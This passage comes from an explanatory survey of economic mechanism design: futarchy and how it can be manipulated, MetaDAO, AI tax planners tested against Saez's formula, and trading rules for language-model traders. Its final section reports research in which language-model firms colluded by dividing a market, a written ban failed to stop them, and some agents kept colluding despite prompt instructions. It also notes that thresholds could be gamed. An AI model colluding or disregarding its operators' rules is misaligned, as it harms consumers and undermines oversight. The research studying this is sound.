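The theory describes only a tendency, since consumer groups and politicians sometimes organise people with small losses. Software that studied proposals and voted on its owner's behalf could help small users by cutting the 300-credit cost. If each user had one vote, the 300 small users would then outvote the five. They might still lose a token vote, where large holders have more votes, and the votes on lending rates described below show how large holders use that advantage.

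### Binding the group to a rule

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that even well-meaning policymakers with good information can do better by giving up the freedom to choose. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But people know that the government will want to protect the houses once they are there, so they build anyway unless the government cannot go back on its announcement.

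The pool has a similar problem. Suppose an outside firm must spend 100 credits to adapt its software to the pool, which would then save it 150 credits in other costs. The pool's owners promise to charge only 30, which would leave the firm 20 credits better off. Once the firm has spent the 100, though, it would pay up to 150 rather than leave, and the owners will be tempted to charge 140. A firm that expects this never adapts its software, and both sides lose. A fee that the owners cannot change would solve the problem.

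However, nobody can write a rule for events that nobody foresees. A fixed fee stays the same even if half the machines fail or a new kind of agent floods the pool with tiny jobs. A group can add an emergency clause, but whoever decides what counts as an emergency then has discretion again. Hanson also warns that better ways to bind the future would let earlier generations take advantage of later ones.

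### Voting on goals, betting on policies

Voters often disagree about both what they want and which policy would achieve it. Under *futarchy*, a system Hanson proposes, elections would settle only the first question. Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy* argues that countries often adopt policies that informed people already know to be harmful. A betting market would give those people a reason to reveal what they know.

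Central-bank interest rates are one of Hanson's main examples. The government defines a score for the economy, such as growth minus unemployment and inflation over the next forty quarters. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays out in proportion to that score. Each week there are three markets in the contract, one for raising the rate, one for lowering it and one for leaving it alone. As in the market forecast for the pool's price, trades count only in the market for the option the bank chooses.

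Suppose a trader expects a score of 60 if the bank raises the rate, and buys the contract in the market for a rise at 55. If the bank raises the rate and the score is 60, the trader makes 5. If the bank does not raise it, the trader gets the 55 back. The trader therefore has to think only about what will happen if the rate goes up, and the price becomes a forecast for that case. If this price stays above the price in the no-change market all week, the bank raises the rate.

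Betting markets have a good forecasting record. Hanson cites a comparison in which they were more accurate than major polls of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 cases. But those markets did not decide who became president, and a market that makes decisions gives people new reasons to distort it. People could also distort the score. Representatives who wanted a particular road could define the score so that building the road raises it. Hanson would rely on courts and public outrage to prevent this.

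### Buying a decision

A rich trader might try to get a policy adopted by pushing up its price. Hanson argues that other traders would profit by betting against anyone they knew to be doing this. They may not know how strongly a particular trader wants to move the price, but they will overestimate this about as often as they underestimate it, so on average manipulators only add noise. The money manipulators lose also attracts better-informed traders. Hanson cites laboratory and field studies in support.

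*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that attackers have an advantage in organisations that adopt a proposal if traders expect it to raise the price of the organisation's token. Suppose a consultant asks for $1 million for useless work. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1 if it failed, and the rules require the "pass" price to be 2% above the "fail" price. The consultant must therefore buy at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents a token. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the attack costs $400,000 and brings in $1 million. It becomes unprofitable only if they sell more than 25 million. If the proposal fails, the trades are void and the consultant loses only the cost of submitting it.

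One commenter objects that a successful raid would make holders expect more raids, so the token would fall much further. If it were worth $0.92 after the vote, the consultant would overpay by 10 cents per token, and buying 10 million tokens would use up the whole $1 million. The post's author answers that each new proposal would face the same test, so one success would not necessarily lead to another.

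Threats are harder to deal with because they work even when every price is accurate. The post describes a trading firm that demands an overpriced $500,000 contract and threatens to withdraw its services if refused. The threat lowers the "fail" price from $1 to $0.965. The contract would reduce the token's value to $0.99, but that is now more than 2% above the "fail" price, so the proposal passes. The post suggests having reviewers block such proposals, but says that dishonest reviewers could approve their own and block everyone else's.

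### Correlation and cause

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, objects that these markets reveal correlations and not what a decision would cause. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes a real market that Bolton Bailey used to test one of Dynomight's examples. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 if it lands heads. The organiser reveals which way coin B lands a day before trading ends, then flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and cancels the bets on the other.

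Before the announcement, coin A was the slightly better choice, but traders priced B far above it, with good reason. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip A, and all bets on B would be void. Bets on B would therefore rarely count unless B was certain to land heads. Similarly, if a central bank usually cuts rates when it has private news of a recession, traders will forecast a poor economy after a cut, even if the cut would help.

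Hanson accepts that the prices were misleading and blames new information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. The bias disappears if the decision follows directly from the price, with no new information in between. If the best time to decide is uncertain, the group can hold a new market at each possible moment and include "wait" as an option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests rejecting at random about 5% of the changes that the market would have approved. Because these rejections don't depend on the state of the world, they show what happens without a change, but forecasts for approved changes could still be biased.

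The fix is harder to apply when the person making a proposal controls the information. The Ethereum forum post gives the example of a $600,000 marketing campaign that is worth $1.2 million if a partner joins and $100,000 if not. The partner has a 20% chance of joining, so the campaign loses $280,000 on average. If the partner's decision is due during trading, early buyers will price the campaign mostly as if the partner had joined, since that is when it is most likely to pass. Where the rule uses an average price over several days, those early prices can help the campaign pass even if the partner declines.

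The post therefore proposes settling bets only in a randomly chosen share of cases, and deciding those cases at random. Traders would then have to forecast the effect of the policy itself, but manipulation would be cheaper. If one case in ten settled this way, with a coin toss to decide it, the consultant who overpaid by $400,000 would lose that money only one time in twenty, for an average cost of $20,000. Honest traders would also have less reason to correct the price, because most of their bets would be void.

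### What happened at MetaDAO

A *DAO*, or decentralised autonomous organisation, keeps its funds and rules in blockchain programs that its members can change by vote. MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023, uses markets instead of votes. Traders bet on what the price of its token will be if a proposal passes and what it will be if the proposal fails. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, trading lasts three days, and a proposal passes if its average "pass" price is at least 3% above the average "fail" price. The goal is always a higher token price, so members do not vote on a goal as they would in Hanson's design.

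Other traders have defeated at least one expensive attempt at manipulation. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, MetaDAO's founder says a trader spent $250,000 trying to win approval to buy $50,000 of tokens below the market price, and failed. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that in October 2025 the market also rejected a plan to sell $6 million of tokens to two investment firms at a discount of about 30%. Both proposals were fairly easy to judge, since any holder can see that selling tokens below the market price reduces the value of the rest.

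Ranger Finance, a company that had raised money through MetaDAO, was a more difficult case. In March 2026 some holders of its token accused it of misstating its 2025 revenue and proposed closing its treasury. The market approved the plan after three days, and MetaDAO removed $5.04 million to return to holders, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets* (2026). Supporters saw this as proof that investors could protect themselves, while critics said that uninformed traders had forced a bad decision. Ranger later shut down. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down* (2026) reports that the company blamed the loss of its treasury, which had disrupted its plans for staff and suppliers, and a later hack of another service. The decision may have been right for the holders, but the measure used to make it did not include the interests of staff and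 customers.

Large holders still have an advantage. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* describes a group that won approval to buy out a project's other holders at $0.15 a token. The group's stake was already so large that opposing it looked unattractive. MetaDAO also has gatekeepers of the kind the forum post recommends. According to a company disclosure that Blockworks summarises, any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel a proposal.

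By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. But MetaDAO's revenue fell from $2.52 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. An earlier Galaxy report, *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, found few participants in most of these DAOs. One of them, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 voters over four decisions, but some may have voted in the hope of receiving free tokens.

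MetaDAO has shown that an organisation can run on such markets and that the markets can resist some manipulation. Its best-known decisions concern token sales, buyouts and treasuries, so they are weak evidence of whether traders could choose a good tax rate or fee for a large population. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) is closer to Hanson's original idea. It proposes that members of research DAOs vote on performance measures and traders forecast which projects will improve them, and it tests this on past data and in simulation.

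### Voting on objectives for a machine

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, also separate goals from policies, but they replace the traders with an AI system called the Principal. In their proposal, *Social Environment Design*, participants vote on an objective, and the Principal searches for the policy parameters that best achieve it. The participants then respond to the new policy in their own interest, as in any leader-follower game. After several rounds of activity, they vote again, and the economy continues from where it was.

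Their example is a game in which players pick apples. If they strip an area bare, its apples never grow back. The Principal taxes apples at three rates, one for each income bracket, and divides the revenue equally. It does not choose its own goal, which is to maximise

η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the player with fewest).

Each player has a fixed degree of selfishness, and η, a number between 0 and 1, is the average across players. If five players have values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, then η is 0.48, and the Principal gives nearly equal weight to output and to the poorest player.

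This division of labour avoids one problem with voting on several parameters. The players choose a single number and the Principal calculates three tax rates from it, so nobody can exploit the order of votes on the rates. A group that voted on several objectives at once could still keep replacing one choice with another without settling, and whoever lists the possible objectives keeps some of the chair's power.

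Averaging has the same weakness in the apple game as it does for the fee. If the players reported their own values, the player whose value is 0.7 could report 1 and raise η to 0.54. A median would remove that incentive if the players' preferences over η were single-peaked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues leave truthful voting to future work, and they publish code for the game but no experimental results.

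A simulation has an advantage over a conditional market because the Principal can impose a tax on simulated players and observe its effects, instead of inferring them from bets that count only if the tax passes. However, the accuracy of the results depends on how realistically the simulated players behave, and the paper lists realistic human behaviour among its unsolved problems. Kydland and Prescott's objection also applies, because the Principal pursues only the objective from the latest vote. A player who leaves trees standing in the expectation of low future taxes has no guarantee that taxes will stay low. The framework allows a limit on how much each new policy can differ from the last, but the apple game does not use one.

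## Tax and redistribution rules in experimental economies

Income tax is a hard test of steering because a few rates apply to everyone and the two usual goals, high output and equal incomes, conflict. Governments can rarely experiment with these rates on real populations, so since 2020 researchers have compared ways of setting them in small artificial economies. Most of these economies use simulated workers, and some use paid human players.

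### Saez's formula

Most of these experiments use the same benchmark, a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate, meaning the rate on the next dollar earned, at each level of income.

Suppose a government raises the tax rate by one percentage point on income between $50,000 and $51,000. The 300 people who earn more than $51,000 each pay $10 more, or $3,000 in total, and the government shares the money equally among the whole population. The government values a dollar held by these 300 people at 25 cents and a dollar shared by everyone at a full dollar, so it counts the transfer as a gain of $3,000 − $750 = $2,250.

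But nine people have incomes inside the band, and they now have less reason to earn more. If the rate rose from 50% to 51%, they keep 49 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, which is 2% less. Suppose they respond by earning 1% less. Their incomes fall by about $4,500 in total, and the government loses half of that, $2,250, in tax. The gain and the loss are equal, so 50% is the best rate for this band.

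The general formula is

τ = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + α*e*).

Here *G* is the value the government places on a dollar held by people above the band, 0.25 in the example. The *elasticity* *e* is the percentage by which incomes fall when people keep 1% less of each extra dollar, here 0.5. α is the income level multiplied by the number of people per dollar of income at that level, then divided by the number of people above it. In the example, α is 50,000 × 0.009 / 300 = 1.5. If *e* doubled to 1, the best rate would fall from 50% to 33%.

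The calculation assumes that people's incomes do not depend on one another. It includes the tax lost from the nine people who work less but leaves out any effect on the people who sell things to them.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) trained a tax planner and the workers it taxed at the same time. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade and build houses, and the planner cannot see their skills, as in the house-building experiment described earlier. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill, and every action takes effort. Each worker learns by trial and error to get the most money for the least effort. The planner, a separate neural network, sets rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years and returns the revenue to the workers in equal shares. Each rate can take 21 values, from 0 to 100% in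 steps of five points, so the planner can choose from about 1.8 billion schedules.

Training the workers and the planner together is unstable. A worker that faces high taxes before it has learned to earn money may learn not to work at all. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced effort costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the workers to a wide range of random taxes before the planner began to optimise. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve, partly because it evaluated taxes using workers that had not yet learned to respond to them.

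In a simplified economy where each worker chooses its hours once and nobody trades, the planner's tax rates nearly matched those from Saez's formula. In the house-building economy, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers, the product of equality and total output was 12% higher, and a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer workers was 8% higher. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The comparison was fair to the formula because the researchers tried many elasticities and used the one that worked best, which was about 3. A standard statistical estimate from the workers' incomes and taxes gave 0.87.

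The gap arose largely because the workers' incomes depended on one another. Only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, so the prices of these materials fell and the two least skilled workers earned less from selling them. The formula does not account for this effect of taxing the richest worker on the incomes of the poorest.

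The workers also learned to lower their tax without hiding any income. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 70. High earners in the simulation moved work between years to get this saving. Doing so lowers tax only where a higher bracket has a lower rate, as under both the planner's schedule and Saez's. The workers did not do it under US rates, which rise with income. The planner lost revenue this way but still collected more than the alternatives did.

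An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), reported a 16% gain over Saez's formula with simulated workers, then tested a learned tax schedule on people recruited online. They played in groups of four for real money and earned about $11 in half an hour. The test used the learned rates but divided the income thresholds by three, because people earned less than the simulated workers. The schedule performed roughly as well as Saez's formula on equality times output, and was clearly better only than no taxes. It beat every alternative on the measure that favours poorer players.

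This is encouraging, but the human version left out trade, so it could not test whether the planner's schedule handles the interactions that made Saez's formula fall short in the simulation. The team omitted trade because they could not make a trading screen that people found usable. People also blocked one another from resources and trapped one another in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

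### Letting the players choose the rule

The AI Economist's designers chose its goals. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained a network at DeepMind to find a rule that people would vote for.

The game has four players. One player always receives 10 coins per round, and the other three receive equal amounts of 2 to 10 coins each. Each player then decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines how to divide it.

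Suppose the other three players receive 2 coins each and contribute everything, while the rich player contributes 5. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three standard rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each other player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

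Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin contributed, and contributions fell from round to round. Paying players in proportion to the coins they put in encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the gap between rich and poor. The third rule rewards poor players for giving most of what they have, but the rich player in the example put in 5 coins, got back 2.5, and would have done best by contributing nothing. In the experiments, rich players gave less under this rule when the others were poorer.

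Training a network on live players would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues used records of about 4,000 earlier participants to build simulated players that imitated human play. These players tended to vote for whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins, and the network searched for a rule that would win their votes. The resulting rule resembles the third rule in the table, with a penalty for free riding that returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins.

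New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to play again for more money. The chance of playing under a rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment by coins contributed and 54.5% against payment by fraction contributed. When inequality was greatest, it won 47.4% against payment by fraction contributed and so had no reliable lead. It also won 62.4% against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and received £2 for each vote they won.

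Three poorer players can always outvote one rich player, so a majority could in principle support taking everything the rich player contributes. In this game, the rich player could respond by keeping the 10 coins out of the fund, which limited how much the others could gain from such a rule. A minority that cannot withdraw its contribution lacks this protection. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities at the expense of minorities.

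### A hundred language-model workers

The workers in *LLM Economist* make their decisions in ordinary language. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, plays 100 workers and also the planner. Each worker has a fixed skill *s*, which determines its pay per hour and comes from 2023 US census data. It also has a written personality, such as a teacher who supports public services or a company founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. At each step, a worker chooses to work *l* hours a week, between 0 and 100. Its income before tax, *z*, and after tax, *ẑ*, are

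*z* = *sl*

*ẑ* = *z* − *T*(*z*) + *R*,

where *T*(*z*) is the tax and *R* is the rebate, an equal share of all the tax collected. The worker's utility is

*u* = (*ẑ*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − ψ*l*^δ.

The first part of a worker's utility is the value of money, and η sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the worker gets richer. The second part is the burden of work, which ψ and δ control. In the experiment with seven tax brackets, workers also lose a fixed amount of utility whenever the model, playing the worker, judges the taxes unacceptable. For example, when playing a founder who earned about $180,000, the model responded that it was satisfied because it kept 68 cents of the next dollar and paid about 22% of its income in tax.

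The planner tries to maximise total welfare, Σ*u*ᵢ/*z*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is a worker's utility and *z*ᵢ its income. Dividing by income gives a worker on $20,000 five times the weight of one on $100,000. It also makes the welfare figures hard to interpret, because measured welfare can rise when a worker becomes worse off. For example, a worker with a utility of 100 and an income of 50 adds 2 to the total, but if its utility drops to 80 and its income to 30, it adds 2.67.

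At the start of each tax year, the planner reads a summary of incomes, utilities and its best past results, and changes each rate by at most 20 points. Neither the planner nor the workers undergo any training. They learn only from the written record, which might tell a worker that its utility fell when it cut its hours, so it should work more. The length of the tax year made a large difference:

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Tax years, roughly | Welfare as share of optimum |
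|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

Workers need time to adjust to new tax rates because they find their best hours by trial and error. After a tax change, their utility kept improving for about 120 steps. A planner that reviews the results after eight steps sees workers who are still partly following habits from the old rates, and it may abandon a good schedule before they have adjusted to it. Vasileiou and colleagues' proof about charges that change slowly relative to learning rests on the same idea. Some of the difference in the table may come from practice, though, because workers with 8-step years had only 310 steps of experience in total, compared with 6,000 for those with 128-step years.

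Welfare also depended on the planner's instructions. It fell from 84.9% of the optimum to 63.0% without the advice to return to schedules that had worked well, and to 77.9% without the advice to try new ones. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the planner, welfare reached 98.2% in 5,000 steps, compared with 90.0% with Llama.

With seven brackets, the planner's schedule produced 93% more welfare than US federal rates, and a second schedule, labeled Saez in the paper, produced 114% more. But the search for the second schedule started from the planner's schedule, tried changes to it and kept the best, so its result should be at least as good as the planner's schedule. The comparison therefore shows that small changes could improve the planner's schedule by about 10%, but it doesn't show whether a very different schedule would have been better than both. The abstract claims an improvement over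 Saez, yet the Saez-style schedule also did better in a second experiment with three brackets, where the search again started from the planner's schedule.

The researchers set the dissatisfaction penalty so that a rate one bracket away from what a worker found acceptable would halve that worker's utility. Some of the 93% gain may therefore reflect workers liking the new rates better, with little change in how much they earned or worked.

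### Elections among the workers

*LLM Economist* also lets the workers choose the planner. At the end of each tax year, candidates publish a tax plan with their reasoning, and the workers vote. In one run with three language-model workers, two kept electing each other, though nobody had programmed them to. Their utility stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. The alliance worked because, under majority voting, any two of three voters can divide the benefits between themselves.

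In a run with 100 workers and three tax brackets, the leader changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a new leader happened to choose a very good tax schedule and drifted when a leader with a poor one won. The paper concludes that trying out new leaders can beat a fixed optimal tax when workers want different things. But a peak in a single run does not show that elections raise average welfare, because the average also includes the bad years.

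The paper also claims that regular elections stabilise the economy and ease the Lucas critique, the problem that behaviour observed under one policy may change under the next. The 100-worker run does not look stable, and elections don't obviously improve predictions of how workers will respond to a new tax. If anything, a new leader every year makes such predictions more necessary, because the rates change more often. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would predict workers' hours under the next schedule from their behaviour under the current one and compare the errors with and without elections.

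The planner partly answers the Lucas critique, with or without elections, because it imposes a tax schedule, waits for workers to adapt and measures the result instead of relying on an old estimate of how they respond. This is slow because each trial takes a full tax year. Much of Lucas's concern was also about people planning ahead, which these workers have little reason to do. They cannot save, learn a trade or delay income until taxes fall, so the next leader's policy hardly matters to them. The workers in The AI Economist were closer to the problem Lucas described because they moved income between years.

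### Opposite answers about taxes and output

*TaxAgent*, the simulation with a language model as the government, adds spending, prices, saving and unemployment. A language model also plays each of 50 households, which decide every month how much to work and spend and review their past decisions every quarter. Over 120 simulated months, the language-model government achieved a better combination of equality and productivity than Saez's formula, US tax rates or no taxes. It had no clear advantage in the first 40 months, and inflation was about 8%, higher than under Saez's formula.

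In the AI Economist's house-building world, removing taxes always gave the highest output, because workers kept everything they earned. In *TaxAgent*, removing taxes gave the lowest productivity and unemployment above 10%. *TaxAgent* measures productivity differently, by households' average wealth, but the economies also work differently. A builder in the AI Economist earns a fixed number of coins for every house, however many houses there are. In *TaxAgent*, prices and wages fall when households buy less than the economy produces. Redistribution may therefore help by giving money to households that will spend it, although the paper does not isolate this effect. If a government used either simulation to decide whether taxes raise or lower output, the answer would depend heavily on how the simulation models demand.

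*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* presents a system for a planner that does not know workers' skills. One part of the system infers hidden traits such as skill from complete records of past behaviour, and a second part learns to make the same inferences while events are still unfolding. The system also learns to predict how workers with different traits will respond to a policy, so the planner can train on these predictions and needs fewer trials with the real workers. In tax design and two other tasks, the system outperformed other learning methods and needed less data.

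If a planner infers workers' skill and taxes them more when it seems high, skilled workers gain by hiding it. The mathematical argument for this method assumes that a worker with a given skill always responds to a policy in the same way, which would not hold if workers learned to disguise their skill.

### From simulated workers to real people

Even a simulation that is unrealistic in some ways can reveal a weakness in a tax. The AI Economist used a simulation with only four workers to show that lower rates on high incomes reward people for bunching their earnings into one year, and an official could check a real tax code for the same problem. The simulation can't predict how many people would do this, because that depends on things it leaves out, such as whether employees can choose when they are paid.

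The best tax rates from a simulation are less useful. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original AI Economist recommended marginal rates above 50% at every income and up to 80% on lower incomes, which few governments would consider.

To test how much the choice of simulated people matters, Koster and colleagues trained a second version of their network with players who maximised their own earnings. They then let real people choose between the two versions' rules. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the rules were about equally popular. When starting coins were unequal, the version trained on selfish players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, and everyone was worse off. Across all conditions, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human behaviour.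 Training with selfish players was therefore adequate when starting coins were equal, but not under the inequality that redistribution is meant to address.

Forecasts should be more reliable for AI agents than for people, since the agents' owners can test a rule on copies of them. The hundred Llama workers are probably a better guide to a market of Llama agents than to American taxpayers. That advantage lasts only until the owners switch to another model or change its instructions.

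When the participants are people, a designer needs to know how they will behave under a new rule, but can observe this only after introducing it. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method that works in rounds. People first play under a random rule and vote. The designer then trains simulated players on the results and uses them to improve the rule, and new people play under the improved version. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives that researchers had designed by hand.

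Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that players who know their choices will train the next rule could manipulate it by acting differently. In the investment game, for instance, rich players could contribute little during the early rounds so that the designer concludes they will give only if the rule treats them generously.

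## Market rules and penalties for language-model traders

The tax experiments changed rates but not the rules of trade, which determine who makes offers, who can accept them and in what order. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how much these rules matter by placing the same language-model agents, with the same goods to trade, in markets with five different sets of rules.

### One market under five rules

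Each market has four buyers and four sellers, and each agent can trade one unit per period. A unit is worth 100, 90, 70 or 50 credits to the buyers and costs the sellers 30, 45, 65 or 85. Each agent knows its own value or cost and the public history of earlier periods.

In a *call market*, everyone submits a sealed price. The organiser matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stops when a bid is below the asking price. If all the agents state their true values and costs, the possible matches are:

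| Match | Value to buyer | Cost to seller | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 4 | 50 | 85 | −35 |

Three trades are best, because together they gain 120 credits and a fourth would lose 35. At any price between 65 and 70, exactly three buyers and three sellers want to trade.

A call market also loses little value when traders bluff somewhat. Suppose every buyer bids 10 credits too low and every seller asks 10 too much. The third buyer then bids 60 while the third seller asks 75, so they don't trade. That trade was worth only 5 credits, so the market still realises 115 of the possible 120.

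Two of the other rules use posted prices. In one, sellers name prices and each buyer picks one or passes; in the other, the roles are reversed. In a *continuous double auction*, the format of most stock exchanges, agents arrive in random order and can accept the best standing offer, post their own, or pass. Chupilkin's version gives each agent one turn per period. In bilateral bargaining, the organiser pairs buyers and sellers at random, each side names one price, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

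Chupilkin ran ten markets of five periods for each combination of rule and model. The table shows the share of the 120 credits that the agents realised. The average also includes a fourth model, GPT-5 mini.

| Trading rule | Average | Trades per period | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
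| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 1.52 | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 1.41 | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

Gemini was the best model in call markets and the worst in double auctions, so testing a model under one rule reveals little about how it will do under another.

Some of the loss in bargaining comes from the random pairing, which often matches buyers with the wrong sellers. Even if every pair that could gain from a trade had made one, the average would have been about 101 credits, or 84% of the maximum. Gemini's agents came close to that limit, while Claude's often failed to agree when both sides could have gained.

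Prices were a poor guide to how well a market worked. Bargaining produced prices closest to the ideal range of 65 to 70, yet it wasted the most. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. The agents who posted prices apparently made generous offers to make sure someone would accept. An official who saw the high prices in the buyer-posted market might suspect the sellers of colluding, even though the buyers had set those prices.

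Newer models also struggle with double auctions. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which human traders' prices had settled close to equilibrium. With GPT-5.4 as the traders, the market realised 36% to 67% of the possible gains, depending on the round. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, reaching 91% in the final round. The GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time until time ran out. A minimum improvement of ten cents would close a one-dollar gap in ten steps instead of a hundred, so changing this one number might help, but the experiment did not test it.

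### Dividing a market without an agreement

Sellers can collude, holding back competition to keep prices high, even in a market that matches buyers and sellers well. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) study collusion in a game of *Cournot competition*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms can each make two products. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see past prices and market shares.

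Suppose the price of each product is $100 minus half its total quantity. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 per round. Under *market division*, each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival. Both prices rise to $70, and each firm earns $1,800.

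A firm could break the arrangement by making 20 units of its rival's product and earn an extra $200 that round. But if the rival then went back to competing, the firm would earn $356 less in every later round than under market division. Two firms that look ahead can therefore keep the market divided without making an agreement.

### A ban and a schedule of fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, running each 90 times. The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. In the first condition, the prompt told the agents only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, it also banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring their decisions. In the third, software enforced a published schedule of sanctions.

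The researchers graded each run by how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialised, compared with the competitive outcome.

| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. Pairs of Grok agents colluded less under it, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more. Enforced sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings.

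The enforcement works as a loop. Each round, a program that uses no language model checks the firms' quantities for four warning signs:

- both firms change their output in the same direction at once
- their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominates a product
- a firm concentrates on one product

When a sign crosses its threshold, the program opens a case, and a second program applies the sanction listed in the schedule. The first sanction is a warning. If the problem continues, the firm pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last resort is suspension from the market for a few rounds. After two clean rounds, a firm earns a credit that lowers the fine. Before each decision, each firm receives a prompt with its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

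The published penalty schedule did not deter the agents on its own. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs.

### What the enforcer has to see

To run this loop, the enforcer has to know how much of each product each firm makes in every round. It also needs the power to take money from the firms and an estimate of what competition would look like, so that it can set the thresholds.

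It does not have to read the agents' reasoning or prove that they made an agreement. That is an advantage because collusion without an agreement is largely legal in the major economies, according to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). In the paper's experiments, agents based on DeepSeek-R1 kept colluding even when the prompt told them not to. The paper recommends testing agents' behaviour in realistic situations before anyone lets them make market decisions.

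Sanctions based on market shares can miss other kinds of collusion. Suppose both firms in the example make 30 units of each product. Both prices are still $70, and each firm earns $1,500, which is more than it would earn by competing. But neither firm specialises or dominates a product, so the researchers would not grade this as collusion. The check for unusually similar outputs might catch this arrangement. Total profits fell by 16% under enforcement, but this could be due to fines as well as lower prices. The researchers acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, as Goodhart's law would predict.

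An enforcer can also punish innocent firms. Struski and colleagues warn that prices above the competitive level are weak evidence of collusion, because language-model traders often fail to reach that level even without colluding.

### Fines that grow with the overcharge

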